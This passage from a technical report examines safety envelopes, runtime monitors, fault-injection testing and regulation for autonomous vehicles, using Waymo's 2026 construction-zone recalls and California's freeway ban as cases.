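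The simulation also tested an easier kind of ignorance than ice would cause. The learned part is a Gaussian process, which forecasts by comparing the present input z with recorded inputs Z. Its variance is

> s² = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)[K + σₙ²I]⁻¹k(Z, z),

where the function k measures how similar two inputs are, K contains this similarity for every pair of recorded inputs, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The recorded results do not appear in the formula. The variance therefore depends on whether the car has been in a similar situation before, and not on whether it still behaves as it did then.

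If the prior variance k(z, z) is 1 and the noise variance σₙ² is 0.01, the standard deviation with no data is 1, and the limits tighten a lot. A single recorded input identical to the present one reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1. It would be just as small if that record came from dry asphalt and the car were now on ice, unless the input revealed the ice. So the method protects a controller that has no experience, but one with plenty of experience on dry roads may drive onto ice with a narrow margin and a wrong forecast.

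The controller can partly correct for this by replacing a recorded point when a new one nearby gives a clearly different result, but the old data affect its forecasts until it does. It also takes the road's friction coefficient μ from a separate estimator and caps the turning rate it aims for at μg/v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the vehicle's speed. At 65 km/h the cap is about 28° per second for μ = 0.9 and 6° per second for μ = 0.2. If the estimate stayed at 0.9 on ice with a true μ of 0.2, the controller could aim for more than four times the turning rate the tyres could deliver.

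A controller can detect a danger and still respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes this problem on flooded roads, where deep water can cause a car to lose control. On faster roads, Waymo's cars could detect a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. Slowing down is a reasonable response to reduced grip, but if the car still enters deep water, its brakes and steering may both stop working as the model predicts.

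### Changed sensing

An envelope that is correct for the car can still fail if the software misjudges the car's state, as it did when the sensor overstated the gap by 6 m. Errors in speed are also dangerous, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s but the measured speed is 13.5 m/s, the monitor computes a stopping distance of 21.9 m instead of 26.25 m. A fallback that starts 21.9 m from an obstacle is then 4.3 m short, and the car hits the obstacle at 7.2 m/s.

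If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can shrink the envelope to match. Suppose the gap may be up to e_d smaller than measured and the speed up to e_v higher. The monitor then requires

> d̂ − e_d ≥ D(v̂ + e_v),

where D is the stopping distance and the hats mark measured values. With e_d = 1 m and e_v = 0.5 m/s, a car that measures 15 m/s needs a measured gap of 28.8 m, or about 2.5 m more than with perfect sensors. This protects the car as long as the errors stay within their bounds, but an emergency can push them outside. In a skid on ice, for example, the wheels can turn more slowly than the car is moving. A car that measures its speed from its wheels then computes too short a stopping distance just as its brakes become weaker.

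#### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. It computes a score for each input, such as the distance to the nearest training example or the disagreement between several networks, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Mud covering a camera lens would probably trigger the alarm, and the monitor could then stop using that camera.

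The threshold is hard to set. If ordinary images exceed it 1% of the time, a camera that takes ten images a second causes a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Reducing this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would require a threshold that only one ordinary image in 36 million exceeds, and the detector would then miss many unusual scenes. A persistence check would remove some of the false alarms but add the delay described earlier.

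A more basic problem is that unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate danger. A carnival float may look unlike anything in the training data, yet the car can stay behind it. Black ice can look like wet asphalt, and if a camera freezes and keeps sending its last image, that image still looks ordinary. To catch the ice and the frozen camera, the monitor has to compare what it predicted with what happened. If the car commands braking at 6 m/s² but slows at only 2 m/s², something has changed, even if the road looks familiar. The monitor can detect a frozen camera because the scene stays still while the wheels turn.

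This second kind of check is often more useful for an envelope because it tests the assumption that the proof depends on, but the car has to act before the check can work. Neither check supplies the correct state, so the fallback still needs a sensor that the failure has not affected.

#### Statistical error bounds

Instead of guessing how large the errors can be, engineers can take the bound from recorded drives, as in the parking planner JEPA-Shield. They sort the largest forecast errors from n drives and use the one at position

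> (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

where δ is the failure rate they accept. With 1,000 drives and δ = 5%, this is the 951st smallest error, and the 95% guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

The method requires the new drive to resemble the recorded ones, and even then its guarantee is only an average over all drives. If one drive in 1,000 contains an emergency, a bound that fails in every emergency and nowhere else still covers 99.9% of drives, which is more than the stated 95%.

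Engineers could compute a separate error bound from emergencies alone. But even if they set it at the largest of n recorded errors, the lowest failure rate they can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of one in 1,000 would take at least 999 recorded emergencies, and the bound would apply only to emergencies like those.

The period that the rate covers also matters. Zhong and colleagues allowed a 2.5% chance of breaking a limit at each step. At 20 steps a second, a car that planned right up to its tightened limit would have about a 40% chance of at least one breach within a second if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to persist from step to step, which makes breaches less frequent but longer.

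### Changed meaning

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department called these operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The order stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo also paused its freeway trips in other states.

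Closing a lane with cones removes it from the safe set X and changes what may happen next, since a worker can walk or drive a lorry into the lane without looking for traffic. A collision monitor can still classify the lane as safe because it is empty. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs 64.6 m to stop, so if its brakes work, its position estimate is accurate and the closed lane is clear for 200 m, the monitor correctly calculates a margin of about 135 m.

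NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of earlier cases of the same problem. In six events in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

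In the first error, the limit is missing from X. In the second, X includes the limit, but the planner ranks it below another one, as can happen with softened limits. Waymo's June remedy addressed both errors: it improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a construction zone anyway.

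Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, but the incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department noted that the latest incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

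Waymo filed a recall on 19 November that covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries and that the company was still working on a remedy. Until it has one, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. This is the most reliable way to make a broken assumption hold again, because the cars avoid the situation in which it fails, but it also ends freeway service.

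A clear road can be closed without cones. On 6 November a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. A rolling roadblock leaves the road ahead of it empty, so a planner that looks for free space may steer the car there. A stopped school bus with flashing red lights also closes a lane that may be clear. The regulator is investigating whether Waymo's earlier update failed to stop its cars from passing such buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the update.

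A second recall, filed on the same day, shows that a car can detect a limit and then lose track of it. The recall came after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The directions still applied while the officer was hidden, so the car needed to retain them, just as it needs to keep track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

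Once the software has recognised a lane closure, enforcing it is easy, because the safe set then excludes the lane and a filter can keep the car out as it would keep the car away from a wall. The proof does not cover whether the software will recognise the closure from a few cones, a sign or an officer's hand signal. Zheng and colleagues find the same division across the field, where engineers typically manage physical hazards with formal guarantees but still rely heavily on testing for semantic anomalies and out-of-distribution events.

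Waymo's eleven incidents in 40 days show that the June remedy did not solve the problem, but we can't tell whether it helped without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after. Treating every cone as a closure would prevent most incursions, but some cars would then brake or stop in open lanes, in front of drivers travelling at freeway speed.

### Is a conditional guarantee better than none?

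Defenders of formal envelopes accept that every guarantee is conditional, but argue that a proof replaces the vague question of whether the car is safe with several narrower ones. If the envelope is safe whenever the braking, the state estimate and the list of limits are right, then harm within the proof's scope can occur only if one of these assumptions fails. Engineers can monitor each assumption separately and, after an accident, find out which one failed.

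Let pᵢ be how often assumption i fails, mᵢ the share of those failures that the monitor misses, and lᵢ the share of the detected ones that it detects too late for the fallback to work. The rate of unprotected failures is then at most the sum over all assumptions of

> pᵢ · (mᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · lᵢ).

The numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | Failures per million hours | Missed | Detected too late | Unprotected failures |
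|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking is as strong as modelled | 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 145 |
| The state estimate is within its bounds | 500 | 10% | 10% | 95 |
| The software has recognised every limit | 2,000 | 30% | 10% | 740 |

Monitoring reduces the number of unprotected failures from all 3,500 to 980, which supports the defenders. But about three-quarters of the 980 come from the last row, and a better proof about braking would not reduce them. A sum like this also leaves out any assumptions that nobody listed.

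Critics can add that a guarantee may do harm if people forget its conditions. An operator who trusts the envelope may let the car drive faster or closer to other vehicles, and on ice the monitor would still report that this was safe. Some would rather judge the whole system by its results. Rivers cites Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is relevant evidence about ordinary driving, but like the statistical bounds, it is an average that rare emergencies barely affect.

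The envelope's defenders have the better case when the emergency changes the car's dynamics or sensing. The assumptions are then physical quantities, the car can measure many of them, and even a late correction makes the crash less severe. But when the emergency changes what the situation means, the proof covers only what happens after the software has recognised the limit, and most of the difficulty comes earlier.

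Engineers could settle this disagreement for a particular machine by breaking each assumption on purpose and comparing how long the monitor takes to withdraw its report of safety with how long the machine remains recoverable under the new conditions. A car at 15 m/s that reaches ice 90 m from a stationary lorry has (90 − 63.75)/15 = 1.75 s before it can no longer stop in time. At 70 m it has about 0.4 s. If the monitor needs one second to detect the ice, the guarantee is useful only in the first case, so the answer also depends on how often each case occurs on the roads where the car will drive.

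## What would show that a fallback works?

Even if a fallback stops the car safely all 20 times a developer stages an emergency on a test track, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. Engineers disagree about what would be better evidence. Some want a mathematical proof, some want more tests, either in simulation or with deliberate faults, and others trust only the record on public roads. Regulators increasingly require a safety case, a written argument that draws on all this evidence to show that a vehicle is safe enough.

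| Evidence | What it can establish | Weakness in rare emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The fallback works from every state in the envelope, including states nobody tested | The emergency may break its assumptions |
| Fault injection | How the real machine responds to a particular fault | It covers only the faults that engineers listed, and does not show how often they occur |
| Simulation | How the controller responds to thousands of emergencies, including ones too dangerous to stage | The simulator may contain the same mistakes as the controller |
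| Road record | How often emergencies happen, including ones nobody listed | It contains few emergencies |
| Safety case | How the separate pieces of evidence fit together | A developer can leave out unfavourable evidence |

Much of the dispute is about sample size. Supporters of proof argue that no one can test a fallback in enough emergencies to show that it works, while supporters of testing reply that a proof's assumptions still need testing.

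### How many emergencies are enough?

If a fallback fails in a fraction p of emergencies, the chance that it survives n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a fallback fails in fewer than one emergency in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 4,700 emergencies in total.

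The emergencies also have to be representative. If 1% of the 3,000 involve a computer restart, the test contains 30 restarts, and the fallback could still fail in one restart out of ten. A developer who wants the same bound for restarts alone needs to test 3,000 restarts.

Emergencies are rare in ordinary driving. If a car needs its fallback once in 100,000 miles (an invented figure), it has to drive 300 million miles to collect 3,000 cases. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of miles for the acceptance rates common in automated driving. A developer who updates the software during testing also has to show that the results from earlier miles still apply to the new version.

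California requires much less. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to operate commercially. For heavy vehicles, each phase takes 500,000 miles. If emergencies occur once every 100,000 miles on average, a 50,000-mile phase has a 61% chance of containing none. The testing can still expose frequent faults, since 50,000 miles without a failure rules out a rate above about one in 17,000 miles.

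### Failures that cars share

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. A fleet breaks this assumption because its cars run the same software, use the same servers and may meet the same power cut. Suppose an operator records 3,000 successful fallbacks, but they come from 30 power cuts that each affected 100 cars. A common correction gives the number of independent trials that these are worth:

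> n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cars in each event and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. If the cars always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1, and the 3,000 fallbacks are worth only 30. The bound then rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Even with ρ = 0.1, they are worth about 275, which gives a bound of roughly one in 90. The operator can't estimate ρ from a record without failures, so it has to justify the value in some other way.

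Failures with a shared cause can also do more harm than independent failures with the same average rate. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a power cut. If they fail independently, we should expect an average of one stranded car per power cut. If a common fault makes them all fail together, the average is the same, but in one power cut out of 1,000 the city has to deal with 1,000 stranded cars at once. Testing cars individually cannot distinguish these cases.

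### What a test should report

A success rate alone leaves out too much, because a monitor can miss very few emergencies by braking whenever it detects a shadow, or cause no false alarms by never intervening. A useful test report therefore contains at least five measures.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions | Share of emergencies in which the machine left its recoverable set before the fallback took over | It looks better if the test leaves out hard emergencies |
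| Needless interventions | Interventions per 1,000 hours in which the learned controller would have stayed within its limits | Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention |
| Time to a safe condition | Time from the start of the event until the machine reaches a suitable resting condition and stays there | The mean hides the slowest cases |
| Recovery after a restart | Share of restarts after which the controller regains a correct state estimate without the machine breaking a limit | Restarts on a straight, empty road are easy |
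| Frequency of fallback | Takeovers per 1,000 miles | A low figure may come from a good controller or from a monitor that misses emergencies |

The Cruise crash shows why the definition of time to a safe condition requires the system to remain in that condition. The car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian. A test that stopped timing when the car first stopped would have recorded a fast response, even though the response was dangerous.

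Judging a fallback requires knowing both how often it takes over and how often it succeeds. Suppose it takes over once every 10,000 miles and fails once in 1,000 takeovers. It then fails once every 10 million miles, or about every 100 days in a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. Halving the number of takeovers halves this rate only if the monitor still catches every emergency.

Public reports rarely allow this calculation. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told the federal road safety regulator that crash counts mean little without the number of miles driven. It wants each report to show whether the system had failed or left the conditions it was designed for, whether it had started to move to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were involved.

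California used to require a report whenever a test driver switched off the automated system, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave little insight into safety. The new rule covers takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This removes many routine events, but it may also exclude takeovers made because a fully working car has misread the scene. The state also collects data on hard braking, miles driven and immobilised driverless cars, which should reveal some of the cases the new rule leaves out.

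### A fault-injection protocol

With fault injection, engineers don't have to wait for emergencies. They cause the fault themselves and measure the response. A basic protocol for a car could run as follows:

1. Before the test, the team writes down what counts as a pass and calculates how long the car stays recoverable. At 15 m/s, with a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead, the fallback needs 26.25 m, so the car has 3.75 m or 0.25 s to spare.
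2. The car drives the scene without a fault, which confirms that it can normally handle it.
3. The team repeats the scene with the fault, first at random moments and then at the worst one, just before the car has to respond.
4. It makes the fault last longer in each run until the car fails. The result shows how much margin the design has.
5. It combines faults, for instance a restart while the link to remote staff is down.

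An instrument separate from the car's own systems should measure the car's position and speed throughout the test, because the car's log may contain the error the test is meant to find.

| Fault | How to cause it | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late solver | Hold back the optimiser's answer, for longer in each run | Start the fallback before the spare 0.25 s runs out |
| Lost track | Delete a pedestrian's track as they step off the kerb | Keep a wider margin until the new estimate of their speed settles |
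| Restart | Interrupt the planning computer in the middle of a bend | Follow a stored plan that slows the car, and hand back control only once the state estimate is correct |
| Lost link | Disconnect one car while it waits for advice, then disconnect every car in the test | Reach a suitable resting place without advice |

The lost-link test should continue after the connection returns, since all the cars may then ask for help together.

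To bound the failure rate at one in 1,000 for each of these four faults, the team needs about 3,000 runs per fault, or 12,000 in total, without a failure. At five minutes a run, that takes 1,000 hours, compared with ten million hours to drive 300 million miles at 30 mph. But the runs have to differ in speed, weather, road and traffic, because repeating one scene 3,000 times mainly shows that the car can handle that scene.

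Simulation makes the 12,000 runs cheaper and safer, but its results are useful only if they match reality. The team can check this by repeating a random sample on a track. If the simulator and the track agree in all 100 repeated runs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 3% under the 3/n rule, which is 30 times the failure rate the team wants to rule out. So a million simulated successes can't show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 unless the simulator has passed a much larger check. Simulation is better at finding failures than at ruling them out, because the team can try to reproduce each simulated failure on a real car.

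Fault injection also doesn't measure how often each fault occurs on the road. Engineers have to take that frequency from operating records and multiply it by the failure rate from the tests. An emergency that nobody listed is missing from both numbers until it happens.

### Do safety filters count towards functional safety?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Its standards require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level and to demonstrate that they have done so. Hess and colleagues asked how much a safety filter can contribute. They express the risk as a product:

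> risk = R · P₁ · P₂ · P₃.

R is how often the controller behaves hazardously, P₁ is the chance that this leads to a critical event, P₂ is the chance that the system cannot control the event, and P₃ is the chance that severe harm follows. A filter mainly reduces P₂. Hess and colleagues find that, in the ideal case, the proof reduces P₂ to zero and so removes all the risk from that hazard.

The ideal case requires complete knowledge of the disturbances, the machine's limits and the harmful states, as well as exact measurements. Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose the controller behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, with P₁ = 0.1, P₂ = 0.5 and P₃ = 0.2. Severe harm then occurs once in 100,000 hours. A filter that works perfectly whenever its assumptions hold changes the result as follows:

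| Critical events in which the assumptions fail | P₂ with the filter | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 2% | 0.01 | Once in 5 million hours |
| 20% | 0.1 | Once in 500,000 hours |

Even in the last row, the filter reduces the risk to a tenth of what it would be if P₂ were 1, and to a fifth of its original value. But the proof is equally valid in every row, so a developer can't use it to work out which row applies. That requires evidence on whether the assumptions hold during critical events, when they are most likely to fail.

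Hess and colleagues conclude that filters fit the standards' provisions for risk reduction and for a monitor that intervenes at run time. They add that a filter does not identify the hazards or define the conditions in which the car may drive, so the developer has to do both first. A filter also does not detect that the world has drifted from the training data, although it can still block an unsafe command that results.

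They also expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof could cover a whole class of similar scenes. If a proof covers every gap and speed at which a car approaches a stationary obstacle, engineers need not test each combination. Hess and colleagues treat the size of the saving as an open question. For a complex machine, certifying the safe set may take as much effort as validating the controller. Developers can therefore credit a filter with handling the hazards within its model, but they still have to test the braking, sensing and recognition of limits on which the model depends.

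### What the standards require

Two road-vehicle standards cover different causes of harm. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a camera that stops working. The developer has to show that the car detects a fault and reaches a safe state before the fault can cause harm. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. The Cruise crash falls mainly under ISO 21448, because investigators found no failed hardware or software. According to Hess and colleagues, the standards also require the system to detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for and to start a controlled fallback.

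Hess and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, newer guidance for AI in road vehicles, calls for supervisory logic that keeps the learned component within set limits, possibly with a backup that uses no AI. This design is close to the Simplex architecture.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. It requires the developer to state safety claims, support them with arguments and evidence, consider a long list of possible hazards, and keep checking the claims once the product is in use. For example, a developer who claims that the car reaches a safe place after a restart would need restart tests to support the claim and field data that could prove it wrong. The standard doesn't set a braking distance or failure rate for the fallback.

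ASTM F3269, an aviation standard revised in 2021, describes a fallback architecture that uses run time assurance to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function need enough assurance for the hazard they guard against, while the complex function may have less, as in Simplex.

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the simplest stops, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The tests can show that a car performs these manoeuvres correctly, but not that it should have stopped there.

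### What regulators require

California has the most detailed rules on how driverless vehicles deal with emergency services. Under regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles electronically, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay out. These provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

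A useful test of the 30-second limit would include a surge of calls, because Waymo's hotline slowed during the San Francisco power cut. If a fleet proves unsafe, the state can limit its size or speed, or restrict where and in what weather it operates.

California also requires a structured safety case but lets the manufacturer choose the standards because, in its view, no single standard covers automated driving. The manufacturer submits a description of how its evidence supports the case, but not necessarily all the evidence. This keeps the file manageable but makes the argument harder to check. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, replies that outside review still depends on the reviewer's judgement, and that outside testers may lack the capacity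 to assess such systems across many complex scenes. Both objections have some merit, but an outside reviewer who chooses the faults and when to inject them would at least stop the developer from selecting only easy tests.

Texas tightened its rules for robotaxis in June 2026, after some had blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

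In July, the federal regulator, NHTSA, issued a call to action over the same problem. It warned that a vehicle unable to interact safely with first responders endangers the public, and told companies to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). First responders had told the regulator that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, were "backsliding". An average over several years could hide such a decline, so operators should report their measures separately for each software version.

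A United Nations forum approved global rules for automated driving in June 2026. The requirements include audited safety management, credible simulation tools, on-board data recording and continuous monitoring, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules were issued as a global technical regulation and as UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Countries such as the United States must write the global technical regulation into their own law before it is binding there, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. For Regulation No. 185, a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end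 of January 2027. The European Union already has its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. An automated car has to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the draft gave no way to measure this and no threshold for sufficient validation. The draft also required a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move, which would have kept the Cruise car from pulling over. The Alliance points out that such an agent may take a long time to arrive.

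The UN texts are weaker on where a car should stop. They call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the requirements set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. The examples of acceptable end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. According to an SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach the condition, but need not report one that reaches it in an unsafe place. If a robotaxi stopped in a live lane, as many did in Wuhan, the stop could therefore count as a successful fallback unless it led to some other reportable event.

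China reportedly suspended new permits after the Wuhan outage and has since published a mandatory standard for vehicles at levels 3 and 4. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the person in a level 3 car fails to take over, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. A system that can only brake in its lane would apparently not comply. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.
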